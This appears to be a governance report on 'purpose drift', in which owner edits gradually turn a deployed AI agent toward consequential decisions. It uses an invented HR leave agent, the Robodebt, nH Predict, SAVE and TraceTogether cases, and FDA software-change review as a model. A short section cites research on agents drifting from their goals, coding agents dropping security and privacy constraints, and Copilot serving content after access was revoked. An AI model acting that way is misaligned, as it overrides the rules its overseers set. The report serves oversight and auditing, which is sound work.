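# Detecting purpose drift in deployed AI agents before it reaches consequential decisions

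## What purpose drift is and how an agent's job changes edit by edit

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as search, databases, email or other software. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer staff questions, handle customer requests and update records. An organisation normally approves an agent for a particular job before deploying it, based on who uses the agent, what data it can reach and where its answers go at that time. After approval, the agent's owner, the person or team that runs it and can change its set-up, keeps adjusting it. Purpose drift is a gradual change in what people use a deployed agent for, away from the purpose the organisation approved.

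Purpose drift can be harmless. If an agent approved to answer questions about leave starts answering questions about parking permits too, it has drifted, but probably nobody is worse off. Drift becomes a problem when the agent begins to contribute to a consequential decision, which is one with serious effects on a person, for example on their work, benefits, credit, health care, education or liberty. An agent can contribute without making the decision itself, as when a manager reads its ranked list before choosing whom to discipline.

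### The parts of an agent

*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a philosophical paper on what makes one AI system different in kind from another, treats a trained model as only part of a system. It describes a system's technical function as predicting, recognising or generating X using Y, where X is the object of the activity and Y is the resources that go into it. An agent's X and Y can both change while its language model stays the same.

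The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is a good starting point for a list of the other parts. It lists the model, instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, tools, and the protocols through which agents communicate with tools and with each other. It also includes logging and controls such as access limits and human approvals.

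A hypothetical company agent answers staff questions about leave. It runs on a general-purpose language model from an outside supplier. Its instructions are a page of ordinary prose telling it to answer questions about annual, sick and parental leave and to send everything else to human resources (HR). Its only tool is a search function, and its data are the leave policy and a calendar of public holidays. It keeps no memory between conversations. Its users are the company's employees, and its output is an answer on the screen of the employee who asked.

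IMDA's list of components has no separate entry for who uses an agent or what happens to its output, but a description of the agent's purpose needs both. For example, a paragraph about someone's sick days is a convenience when that person reads it on their own screen, but it becomes evidence when it is placed in a disciplinary file.

An owner can change nearly all of this from a settings page. Microsoft's documentation for its Employee Self-Service agent, which handles HR and IT questions, lists five key elements: topics (set ways of handling particular subjects), actions, knowledge sources, packages that connect the agent to outside systems such as Workday, and natural-language instructions. The model is not one of the five. To change a topic, the owner opens the agent, selects the topic, edits the text, saves it and tries it out in a test pane. An owner can therefore change an agent in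 a few minutes without doing any machine learning. This report uses "owner edit" to mean any change an owner makes to an agent's instructions, tools, data, memory, users, schedule or the handling of its output.

### Function creep, the older idea

Purpose drift is a special case of function creep, the gradual taking on by a data system of functions it was not set up for. Scholars of surveillance and technology have worried about function creep for much longer. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase, but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data.

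In this definition, "imperceptibly transformative" means that the change looks like more of the same while it is happening but leaves the system doing a different kind of thing. Koops describes this as a non-linear change that looks linear. A database that grows from ten thousand records to eleven thousand has changed in degree. If its operators also begin to search it for suspects, they have started a different activity, though each step towards it may have been no more noticeable than adding the extra thousand records.

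"Contestable" means that people could reasonably object to the change, so it calls for discussion. In the working-paper version, Koops also uses this need for discussion to distinguish function creep from innovation. Innovators also change what a system does, often more drastically. Function creep causes concern partly because of the change and partly because those responsible have not acknowledged it as a transformation, so the debate it needed has not taken place. "Therewith" means that the change is contestable because it was transformative and nobody noticed. "Proper activity" refers to what the system is supposed to do, which depends on norms as well as engineering.

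Precedent is one way that careful people let an agent's purpose drift. In Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), Markus Naarttijärvi looks back on his study of the official papers behind Swedish surveillance law. Once legislators had taken a first step towards preventive surveillance, they presented each further step as unexceptional by pointing to an earlier one. Anyone looking at an edit to an agent naturally makes the same comparison, because the version in front of them is yesterday's, and every edit is small compared with that. Comparing the agent with the baseline, the last version that the organisation reviewed and approved, would expose the drift.

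Arif Kornweitz disputes Koops's framing in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*. He argues that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate, and that calling it an exception flatters the people in charge by implying that they otherwise control the system. Developers build such systems to be repurposed. His example is a system that regulates workers' access to company grounds, which an employer can repurpose to track attendance or check whether workers wear face masks. He also asks who gets to decide what the original purpose was, since whoever decides this also determines what counts as a deviation.

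Kornweitz seems to be right on the first point about agents, because suppliers sell them on how easily customers can extend them. It therefore makes more sense to expect drift and check for it routinely than to wait for a scandal. His other objection is harder to answer. Purpose drift, as defined above, is a departure from the purpose the organisation approved. This definition is practical because somebody can look up the approval, but the approved purpose may still be unfair. If an employer openly approves an agent for ranking staff by absence, there is no purpose drift when the agent does so, though the staff may have every reason to object.

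### Model drift and goal drift

"Drift" already has other uses in AI, and a team that watches for the wrong kind will miss this one.

Model drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs as the data a model receives become different from its training data. For example, a model trained to spot odd patterns of absence before a company moved to home working may do badly afterwards. Testers find the problem by checking outputs against the truth, which is partly why IMDA recommends that testing continue after deployment. Purpose drift, however, can occur without any loss of accuracy, as when an agent correctly ranks employees by absence but nobody approved such a ranking.

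Goal drift is an agent's tendency to stray from its instructions while working. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) calls this task drift and defines it as an agent shifting its objective without authorisation from an authenticated source. Its example is a research agent, assigned to read papers, that begins writing and sending emails. Purpose drift, by contrast, is authorised at every step, because the owner makes the edits and is entitled to make them.

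Researchers have made good progress in measuring goal drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested kept to their goals over 30 steps of adversarial pressure, while *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily drop constraints that conflict with values such as security and privacy. Reducing goal drift does little against purpose drift, however, because an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will also follow the edited ones perfectly. An auditor who compares the agent's behaviour with its current instructions will find a match, since the owner has rewritten the instructions along the way.

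Other sources use "drift" for related problems. *Agent Drift* (2026) deals with behaviour that degrades over long interactions although nobody has retrained the model. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, has a category closer to purpose drift, in which permissions that users gave for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities. One of its cases is Microsoft Copilot, which went on returning cached content from code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. In that case access continued after the owners had decided to end it, whereas in purpose drift somebody keeps deciding to extend the agent's job. The term "purpose drift" itself varies in meaning. The security site NHIMG uses it for an agent that wanders from its approved task within a single session, which this report calls goal drift.

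### Eight edits to a leave agent

After the leave agent is approved, its owner, a small HR team, makes eight edits over several months, each for a reason that a busy colleague would accept.

1. The owner gives the agent read access to HR records, so that it can tell people how many days they have left as well as quoting the policy at them.
2. The owner adds line managers as users in their own right. They have to plan cover for their teams and keep sending HR the same questions.
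3. The agent now summarises a named employee's absences when a manager asks. Managers could already look up these dates one at a time in another system.
4. The agent sends the summaries to managers weekly, which saves them from asking.
5. Managers complain that the summaries are too long, so the agent flags any absence that looks unusual.
6. Some managers receive a dozen flags, so the agent ranks the flagged employees, the most unusual first.
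7. The ranking pre-fills the company's formal warning form with a name, the dates and a sentence describing the pattern. The manager still reads the form and submits it, and HR still signs it off.
8. HR notices that it almost always approves the forms for employees at the top of the ranking, and drops its sign-off for them.

Suppose an employee has hospital treatment every second Thursday. At first she asks the agent how to book medical leave, and it explains. After edit 3 her manager can read a list of her Thursday absences, and after edit 4 the manager gets the list without anyone asking for it. After edit 5 the agent flags patterns such as regular absences on one weekday. She ranks near the top after edit 6, and after edit 7 the agent drafts her a warning. An HR officer might have known about the treatment and stopped the warning, but edit 8 removes the officer from the process. Throughout,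 she can still ask the agent about leave and get a correct answer, so a test of the job it was approved for would find no problem.

None of the eight edits changed the model. Edit 1 changed the tools and data, edit 2 the users, edit 4 the schedule, edits 3, 5 and 6 the instructions, and edits 7 and 8 the handling of the output. In terms of the formula, the agent began by generating answers about leave using the leave policy, and by edit 6 it was ranking people by their absence using HR records. If someone had proposed an agent to pick out employees for formal warnings on the first day, lawyers and staff representatives would presumably have wanted a say. Because the change was spread over eight edits, nobody ever proposed it in that form. This is what Koops means by a change that looks linear but is not.

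Some of the edits are hard to detect even with sensible measures. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to act. Edits 1, 4 and 7 widen the action-space, and edit 8 raises autonomy by removing a human approval. Edits 5 and 6 raise autonomy a little, if the agent judges for itself what counts as unusual. Edits 2 and 3 barely change either. But together they turned an agent that told people about their own leave into one that reports on an employee to someone with power over her.

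Small changes in wording can also escape close review. IMDA warns that small modifications can cascade into larger effects as a system grows more complex. It suggests lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt (the text of the instructions), and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions. Edit 6 may add only one sentence to the instructions. No formal decision depends on the ranking when the owner adds it, so an organisation could follow that advice in good faith and approve the edit as minor.

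Unlike the other edits, edit 8 leaves the agent's task the same, but it allows a warning to reach an employee without anyone in HR having read it. Someone looking only for new functions would miss this change. Naarttijärvi calls such changes safeguard rollbacks. The aim of a measure stays largely the same while the checks around it weaken, usually because someone has argued that the checks stop it from working well. He adds that these changes are less likely to attract attention because they are technical.

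The example is invented, but most of its early steps are ordinary uses of products already on sale. Microsoft's *Employee Self-Service (ESS) Agent Adoption Guide* advises customers to begin with knowledge retrieval and "then gradually expand to actions and integrated workflows", and its sample questions include how much paid leave an employee has left. Microsoft's announcement of the same agent mentions managers reviewing team data. Workday's agent is even closer to the later edits. TechTarget's *Workday embeds Sana AI for HR inside Microsoft Copilot* reports that it answers questions about vacation balances and also lets managers start performance reviews. None of this shows that a customer has followed the path to edit 8. IT Brief New Zealand's *Workday brings HR & finance tasks into Microsoft 365* (2026) notes that Workday's agent works through a company's existing approvals and business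 rules, which is a real protection as long as the company keeps those approvals in place.

If the organisation could do only one full review of the leave agent between the first edit and the last, it would be hard to choose when. Edit 1 gave the agent access to the records on which everything later depends, but a reviewer at that stage would have found a leave agent looking up leave balances. The output first enters a disciplinary procedure at edit 7, but by then managers have had ranked lists for weeks and may already have been acting on them.

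## Documented cases of systems taking on decisions they were not built for

The leave agent is invented, but real systems have drifted in similar ways. Four well-documented cases are Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments; nH Predict, an American tool that forecasts how long patients need nursing care; SAVE, a US government service for checking immigration status; and TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing app. None of them is a language-model agent. Robodebt depended on simple division, and SAVE mostly looks people up in databases, so we can't learn anything about prompts from either. But much of the drift came from decisions about data, users and how to handle output, and an agent's owner makes the same kinds of decisions.

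The four cases are also a skewed sample. They became public through lawsuits, leaked documents, parliamentary questions or inquiries, whereas drift that a system's owner catches in time leaves no such public record. The cases therefore show how drift happens but not how often, and counts of AI-agent incidents have the same weakness.

### Robodebt

Long before Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings welfare recipients declared to its benefits agency, Centrelink, with those employers reported to the tax office. When the two did not match, an officer wrote to the recipient to ask for payslips and, if there were none, could contact the employer. The process was slow, and the department handled roughly 20,000 cases a year.

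The department then proposed a quicker method, which the government adopted as a savings measure in its May 2015 budget. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year, so the department spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. If a student earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, she would correctly declare no income for that period. Averaging would assign her $1,000 for each fortnight on benefits, so she would appear to owe money.

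From 2016 an online system took over most of the officers' work. It told the recipient about the mismatch, and if she did not respond, or could not find payslips from years earlier, it applied the average and raised a debt. Before long the department was starting as many as 20,000 cases a week. The matching had changed little, but an officer no longer checked whether a mismatch meant anything, and the recipient had to disprove the debt. When critics objected in early 2017, ministers replied that earlier governments had matched the same data, which was true but did not answer the objection. Naarttijärvi found the same appeal to precedent in Swedish surveillance law.

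The Australian government stopped relying on averaging alone in its Robodebt scheme in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) puts the unlawful debts between 2015 and 2019 at over $1.7 billion. A Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that about 433,000 people had received them. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

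The earliest warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* also notes the commission's conclusion that people knew from the start that the scheme conflicted with social security law.

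Later warnings had little effect. In 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging could not establish a debt, but the tribunal did not publish such rulings and the department did not appeal, so the point never reached a court. An outside law firm reached a similar view in 2018, but the Department of Social Services never had the firm's draft finalised. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) devoted a section of its report to checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not", including the lawyers and the tribunal.

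Several of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) are about records. The commission wanted departments to document every step of their data-matching programmes and the assumptions behind any savings they forecast. It also wanted a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions. A department that decides to leave legal advice in draft should record its reasons within three months of receiving the draft.

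### nH Predict

Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. When a member leaves hospital after a stroke or a bad fall, the insurer may pay for a nursing home stay, and somebody has to judge how long the patient needs. naviHealth managed these stays for insurers with the help of an algorithm, nH Predict, which estimates a discharge date by comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the algorithm in a 2023 series, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints.

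Several former employees said the nH Predict forecast was useful. They objected to how managers used it after May 2020, when UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth through its Optum division. One former medical reviewer described the job from then on as following the algorithm and setting clinical judgment aside. Managers challenged staff who asked for longer stays and questioned whether those who kept asking needed retraining. For 2022, the company set case managers a target of keeping their patients' combined days within 3% of the forecast. For 2023, it cut the margin to less than 1%.

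The target left a very small margin. In STAT's example, ten patients forecast to stay a total of 100 days could stay at most 101 if the case manager was to meet it. At that rate, one patient who needed an extra week would use up the allowance for seventy patients, unless others left early.

Staff may also have used the forecast for another decision. One current and one former employee told the reporters that staff had used it to screen requests for admission to nursing care, and the current employee said this stopped in the summer of 2023. When the reporters asked about this, naviHealth replied only that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

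UnitedHealth has consistently maintained that nH Predict is a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and that medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria. It rejected as false the allegation that it gives staff incentives to use the tool to deny care. It says the 1% target is one of several performance measures, and that supervisors do not apply it to any individual patient's care.

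The company's account and its former employees' account could both be largely true. A physician can sign every denial while the forecast determines most of them, if the case managers who prepare the files risk their jobs by asking for longer stays. One case manager, Amber Lynch, told STAT that naviHealth fired her partly for missing the length-of-stay target. A supervisor also told staff that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", although a senior manager said that reviewers are trained to read the whole file. Knowing how much the forecast determined denials would require data on how often reviewers departed from it and what happened to the staff who asked them to.

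When Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, the nH Predict algorithm predicted she would need 15 days in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, while staff were still moving her with a hoist. She stayed for nearly three months and was billed almost $40,000, which a judge later ordered the insurer to cover. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The figure does not isolate the algorithm's effect, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

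That order came in a lawsuit that patients' families filed against UnitedHealthcare in November 2023. The judge, John Tunheim, found that federal law ruled out several of their claims but let the contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the central question is whether it kept that promise. The March 2026 order required the company to hand over documents on the development of nH Predict, on how the company evaluated its care coordinators, and on its internal AI Review Board's assessment of the tool. The order did not settle whether the tool decides coverage.

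In May, magistrate judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Under the same timetable, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

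Signs of trouble go back to June 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. The nH Predict algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, would recover in 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not yet dress herself. A single discharge on the predicted date proves little, but a long run of them would have been conspicuous because recovery times vary widely. By 2021, naviHealth staff were complaining in internal messages about denials for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics.

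### SAVE

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), an online service that lets government agencies check a person's immigration status or citizenship. SAVE dates back to a 1986 law, and agencies once used it mostly to find out whether immigrants qualified for public benefits, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in an investigation with ProPublica.

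States could use SAVE to check voters before 2025. *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (Sauer, 2026), the government's filing with the Supreme Court, dates the first agreements with states for this purpose to 2005. But a state needed the voter's DHS immigration number, which voters do not give when they register and which people who are citizens from birth do not have. States also had to pay, and to search for one person at a time. These requirements inconvenienced election officials, but they also prevented nearly everyone on the voter rolls from being checked through SAVE.

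President Trump signed an executive order on 25 March 2025 telling DHS to give states free access to citizenship data for checking voters. On 15 May, DHS and the Social Security Administration agreed to link their records. The expanded service opened on 22 May and let states search by Social Security number and upload whole lists. A DHS official told a video meeting in June that his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) quotes a Justice Department official as saying that the government had checked 47.5 million voter records by early December. Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid* reported that the total passed 67 million before a court intervened in June 2026.

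Social Security records are unreliable evidence of citizenship because immigrants often receive a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and they need not report the change until they want a new card or claim a benefit. If SAVE can't confirm citizenship from those records, it can search other federal databases, and an analyst may look at the case, but the right record can be hard to find. In internal privacy analyses from July and September 2025, DHS staff warned that shortfalls in the data "could cause incomplete or false results". A federal district judge later quoted the analyses in the ruling that Sauer appended to his application.

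Texas ran its entire roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens. State officials sent the names to the counties, which wrote to the voters asking for proof of citizenship and cancelled the registrations of those who did not reply within 30 days. The state had not first checked the names against its own driving-licence records, although many licence holders had shown proof of citizenship to get their licences. The Texas Tribune reported that the state asked for that check only in May 2026 and had the results six weeks later. By September, Texas had confirmed that at least 578 of the 2,724 were citizens, more than one in five (Hutzler, 2026, *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges*).

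An earlier estimate had been much lower. Reporters surveyed Texas counties for the February investigation and found that, in the counties that had made some kind of check, just over 5% of flagged voters had already been shown to be citizens. Many voters had not answered their letters, and a missing reply was not counted as an error. The state's licence check identified citizens without needing a reply.

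Missouri acted faster. It used SAVE to check about 6,000 voters whom it had some reason to doubt, then told counties to temporarily bar those flagged from voting while the state checked the results. Clerks recognised neighbours and colleagues on the lists, as well as people they had helped register at naturalisation ceremonies. After corrections, the list for St Louis County fell from 691 names to 133. When reporters asked the secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether barring voters before verifying the findings was a problem, he said that was a "good point".

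The government's defence resembles UnitedHealth's. Sauer argues that SAVE disqualifies nobody and never definitively states that a person is not a citizen. It reports only whether the federal government can confirm citizenship, and states decide what to do next. That describes the software fairly, but under Missouri's instruction to its counties, a lack of confirmation was enough to keep someone from voting, at least temporarily. The DHS official in charge of SAVE has also said that his agency refers flagged voters for possible criminal investigation.

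In June 2026 the district judge ruled that the expanded system broke the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and struck it down. DHS switched off the new search functions, but a court in Florida then ordered it to restore some of them for four states. On 25 September the Supreme Court suspended the June ruling, so the expanded system can operate while the government appeals (Knutson, 2026, *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*).

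A possible warning came within a day of the launch. By 23 May 2025 Texas had tried to check at least 1,657 records, and nearly 300 of the searches had returned errors, according to The Texas Tribune's *As Texas embraces federal immigration database to verify voter citizenship* (2025). Some of these may have been failed searches rather than wrong answers about citizenship. The agreement of 15 May was a clearer sign, because comparing it with DHS's 2020 public notice for SAVE would have shown a new source of data covering a new population. DHS had published eight such notices between 2001 and 2020, but it did not publish one for this change until 31 October.

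According to the League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026), people outside the government had to work out the change from a tutorial in July and a revised fact sheet in August. The agreement itself appeared on a government website on 25 September, and the League and other groups sued five days later.

SAVE is the least gradual of the four cases. Koops's word "imperceptibly" hardly fits a change made by presidential order, but it better fits the twenty years before, when states were checking small numbers of voters. Because of those earlier checks, the overhaul could pass for an improvement to an existing service, which is how the government still describes it.

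### TraceTogether

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020 and later added a small token for people who did not want to use a phone. Both exchanged Bluetooth signals with nearby devices so that health officials could find people who had been close to someone with Covid-19. In June 2020 the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, assured the public that the data was purely for contact tracing. That autumn the government announced that people would need the app or token to enter many public places, and by January 2021 about 4.2 million people, nearly four-fifths of residents, had one or the other.

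On 4 January 2021 a junior home affairs minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code already allowed them to demand data of any kind, and no engineer had changed the app to make this possible. The next day Balakrishnan admitted to Parliament that he had not thought of that law when he gave his assurance. The government acknowledged one use of the data, in the investigation of a murder committed in May 2020.

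In February 2021 Parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, such as murder and terrorism, and made other uses a crime. The harm is hard to quantify. It was mainly to public trust, since millions of people had adopted the app or token because of a promise that was wrong when the minister made it.

Balakrishnan later said that a member of the public had raised the question with him in late October 2020, more than two months before the government disclosed the answer. A log of every data request, with the requester's name and reason, would have revealed the problem when the police first asked. A lawyer could have found it before the launch by reading the app's privacy statement alongside the Criminal Procedure Code.

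### What changed in each case

| System | Data | Users | Management target | Human step | Record that would have shown the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Same tax data, now averaged over fortnights | No change | Savings forecast in the budget | Officers stopped gathering evidence before a debt | Written procedures before and after; legal advice of 2014 |
| nH Predict | No reported change | Staff reportedly also used it to screen admissions | Stays within 3% of the forecast, then 1% | Physicians still signed denials, but staff had less freedom to disagree | Staff performance goals; share of stays ending on the forecast date |
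| SAVE | Social Security records added | States gained free bulk searches | None reported for results | Some states acted before checking the results | Data-sharing agreement of May 2025; number of searches for each purpose |
| TraceTogether | No change | Police as well as health officials | None | No change | Log of requests for the data |

An organisation that tracked only changes to its software would have detected the purpose drift in SAVE, which needed a new data connection and new search functions, and in the online part of Robodebt. It would have missed the drift in TraceTogether, where the software stayed the same but a second group of people turned out to have a right to the data.

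No software log would have shown the change that former employees reported at naviHealth. The algorithm could have given the same patient the same 17 days in 2019 and in 2023, while the consequences a case manager faced for disagreeing with it changed. Only documents about staff performance recorded that change. The same thing could happen to the leave agent. If the head of HR told her staff to approve 95% of the warnings that the agent drafts, they would still have to sign off, but their approval would hardly protect anyone. Such a target changes how staff handle the agent's output, so it counts as an owner edit if the owner sets it. But a senior manager who has never opened the agent's settings page could set it just as easily, without thinking of it as a change to the agent.

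UnitedHealth answers its critics by saying that its system produces a forecast, and DHS by saying that its system confirms citizenship. A record of an agent's purpose would be incomplete in the same way if it described only the output. It also needs to cover what people may do with the agent's answers and what they must check first. UnitedHealthcare had in effect done this in its coverage documents, which is why its policyholders have written terms to cite against it in court.

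In all four cases, somebody raised the problem or wrote it down well before the system's owners dealt with it. Clinical staff raised it at naviHealth, the privacy analyses recorded it at DHS, and a member of the public raised it in Singapore. Nobody who raised or recorded the problem in these three cases had the power to stop the system or make anyone review it. In Australia, the government decided to stop relying on averaging nearly five years after lawyers first gave advice on it.

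## How medical device makers decide whether a software change needs new review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, can insist on a review, unlike the staff who complained at naviHealth. Once FDA has cleared a device for sale, the manufacturer must consider whether each later change requires another FDA review and record the answer. Device software, like agents, changes often and mostly in small steps, so FDA's method for sorting changes is worth studying closely.

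### What FDA clears

Most devices of moderate risk reach the US market through a premarket notification, or 510(k). The manufacturer tries to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If FDA agrees, it clears the device. The riskiest devices go through a more demanding process called premarket approval.

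A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) before it sells a changed version of a device if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in the intended use. The test is what a change could do, so FDA does not have to wait for evidence of harm. Even a manufacturer that changes its software to make a device significantly safer will probably have to file.

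FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted "significantly" and "major" differently. In October 2017 it tried to reduce these differences with two guidance documents. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) covers software changes, and *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) covers most other changes, including changes in what a device is for. Both are nonbinding advice on how to apply the law. FDA counts bug fixes, hot fixes, patches and tweaks as design changes, so manufacturers have to evaluate a change whatever they call it.

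### The questions for a software change

The software guidance takes the manufacturer through a short series of questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or the device?
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control?
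4. Does it add or alter a safeguard against serious harm, or make a new one necessary?
5. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the manufacturer can usually record the change and release it. A yes to any of the others usually means submitting a new 510(k).

The decision is easiest for security changes. In one of FDA's examples, a manufacturer encrypts a device's configuration file, adds a passcode for remote users and logs them out after a set time. The manufacturer must still check for side effects and, if it finds any, answer FDA's remaining questions.

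A software fix restores a specification only if a written specification already described the correct behaviour. FDA describes two nearly identical faults in a laboratory analyser, where the software merges new records about its chemicals with old ones once a table is full. In the first case, the requirements were right and a programmer had made a mistake, so the manufacturer corrects the code and files a note. In the second, the requirement itself was badly worded. The manufacturer has to rewrite it and add a separate database, which changes the design specification, so it must go on to the questions about risk. An agent's owner who says that an edit "just fixes" something is also claiming that it restores a specification, and nobody can check that claim without a record of what the agent was supposed to do.

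FDA defines serious harm as death, permanent impairment, or injury or impairment that needs professional medical treatment. It asks manufacturers to judge severity before they account for any safeguards. Likelihood is harder to estimate because software faults are systematic. The same conditions produce the same failure every time, so ordinary failure statistics don't apply. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, FDA tells it to use severity alone.

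Adding a new calculated measure to a brain-activity monitor's display requires a 510(k), since an error in the calculation could mislead a physician into a wrong diagnosis. Removing a measure that customers say they never use does not require one at this step, because it creates no new risk. Fixing a motor that becomes hot enough to cause a minor burn does not require one at this step either, because the burn would not be serious. In the last two cases, the manufacturer moves on to the question about safeguards.

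That question catches even changes that add nothing to what a device does. For example, a surgical robot has two sets of position sensors and stops moving if they disagree by more than a set amount. False stops are a nuisance because the surgeon has to press an override button mid-operation. Suppose the manufacturer reduces them by letting the tip of the instrument travel further before the robot stops, and concludes from its own analysis that the wider limit is safe. FDA still expects a new 510(k), because the manufacturer has loosened a limit that was part of the cleared device. The manufacturer would not need one if it instead improved the calculation so that the robot ignored brief disturbances but still stopped within the original limit. HR had a similar reason for dropping its sign-off from the leave agent at edit 8, since the check almost never seemed to stop anything that needed stopping.

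A change that strengthens a safeguard can also need review. If a manufacturer splits an infusion pump's single blockage alarm into two so that a nurse can tell where the blockage is, it must submit a 510(k) because patients depend on that alarm. It doesn't need a 510(k) to print the patient's name on every page of a radiology report if each page already has identifying numbers, because the name only duplicates a safeguard that works.

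In assessing clinical performance, manufacturers consider how a software change works more than how large it is. For example, two updates might both give a laboratory faster results. One shortens the time a sample reacts with the test chemicals, which could alter the result, so it needs review. The other moves samples through the machine faster before the test begins and doesn't affect the chemistry. A new company logo may require changes to dozens of software modules without affecting patients, while an adjustment to the algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms needs FDA review.

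After answering "no" to every question that could require a filing, the manufacturer runs its routine tests. If a result is unexpected, it goes back to the questions. But good test results do not remove the need for a 510(k) if the assessment found that a change could significantly affect safety.

### A specimen check, worked through

One example in the guidance's appendix resembles an office automating part of a procedure. An analyser tests patients' samples and receives each sample's specimen ID from the laboratory's computer system. Some IDs contain characters that the analyser cannot accept, so a result could be linked to the wrong patient. In the cleared version, an operator looks at the result record and decides whether the ID is valid, a manual check that FDA describes as adequate.

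The manufacturer now wants the software to check IDs itself. When the new version detects an invalid ID, it warns the operator, withholds the result and logs the event.

The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) for this change, which replaces the cleared design's manual check for invalid characters with an automatic one. The change is more than a security patch and does more than restore the cleared design. FDA decides the case on the question about safeguards, because the check exists to prevent a serious mistake. If the software missed an invalid character, a patient's results could disappear or be replaced by someone else's, and a doctor might choose a treatment based on the wrong results.

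The outcome is strict, given that the new version looks safer than the old one. It blocks doubtful results that a tired operator might have let through. But the FDA cleared a device in which a person made that check, and nobody outside the company has yet examined how well the software does it. Edit 5 made a similar change to the leave agent, which began to pick out unusual absences that managers had previously judged themselves.

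In a similar example with a different outcome, the software reads the specimen ID "12345%678" as "12345" because it mishandles the percent sign. This mistake could also attach results to the wrong patient, so it is no less dangerous. However, the cleared specification already defined how the software should handle invalid characters, and the manufacturer is only making the code comply, so it writes a note for the file.

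### Stopping small changes from adding up

Each time a manufacturer assesses a change, it compares the new version with what FDA calls the original device, normally the one described in the most recently cleared 510(k), even if it has released other versions since.

Suppose FDA cleared a patient monitor that sounds an alarm within ten seconds, and five later updates each add one second to the delay. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one might accept every update, even though the fifth version can take 15 seconds to sound the alarm, 50% longer than the cleared monitor. Under FDA's rule, the manufacturer must file for a new review once the cumulative effect of the updates crosses the threshold, even if the update that crosses it is no bigger than the earlier ones.

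Manufacturers often release many changes at once, and FDA tells them to assess each one separately and then all of them together. Separate assessment makes it harder to overlook an important change among routine fixes. The joint assessment is meant to catch changes that are harmless alone but not in combination. Manufacturers need not count every line of code as a separate change, but what looks like one change may be several. The companion guidance gives the example of a factory that switches from machining a part to stamping it, which also changes the grade of steel and the part's dimensions.

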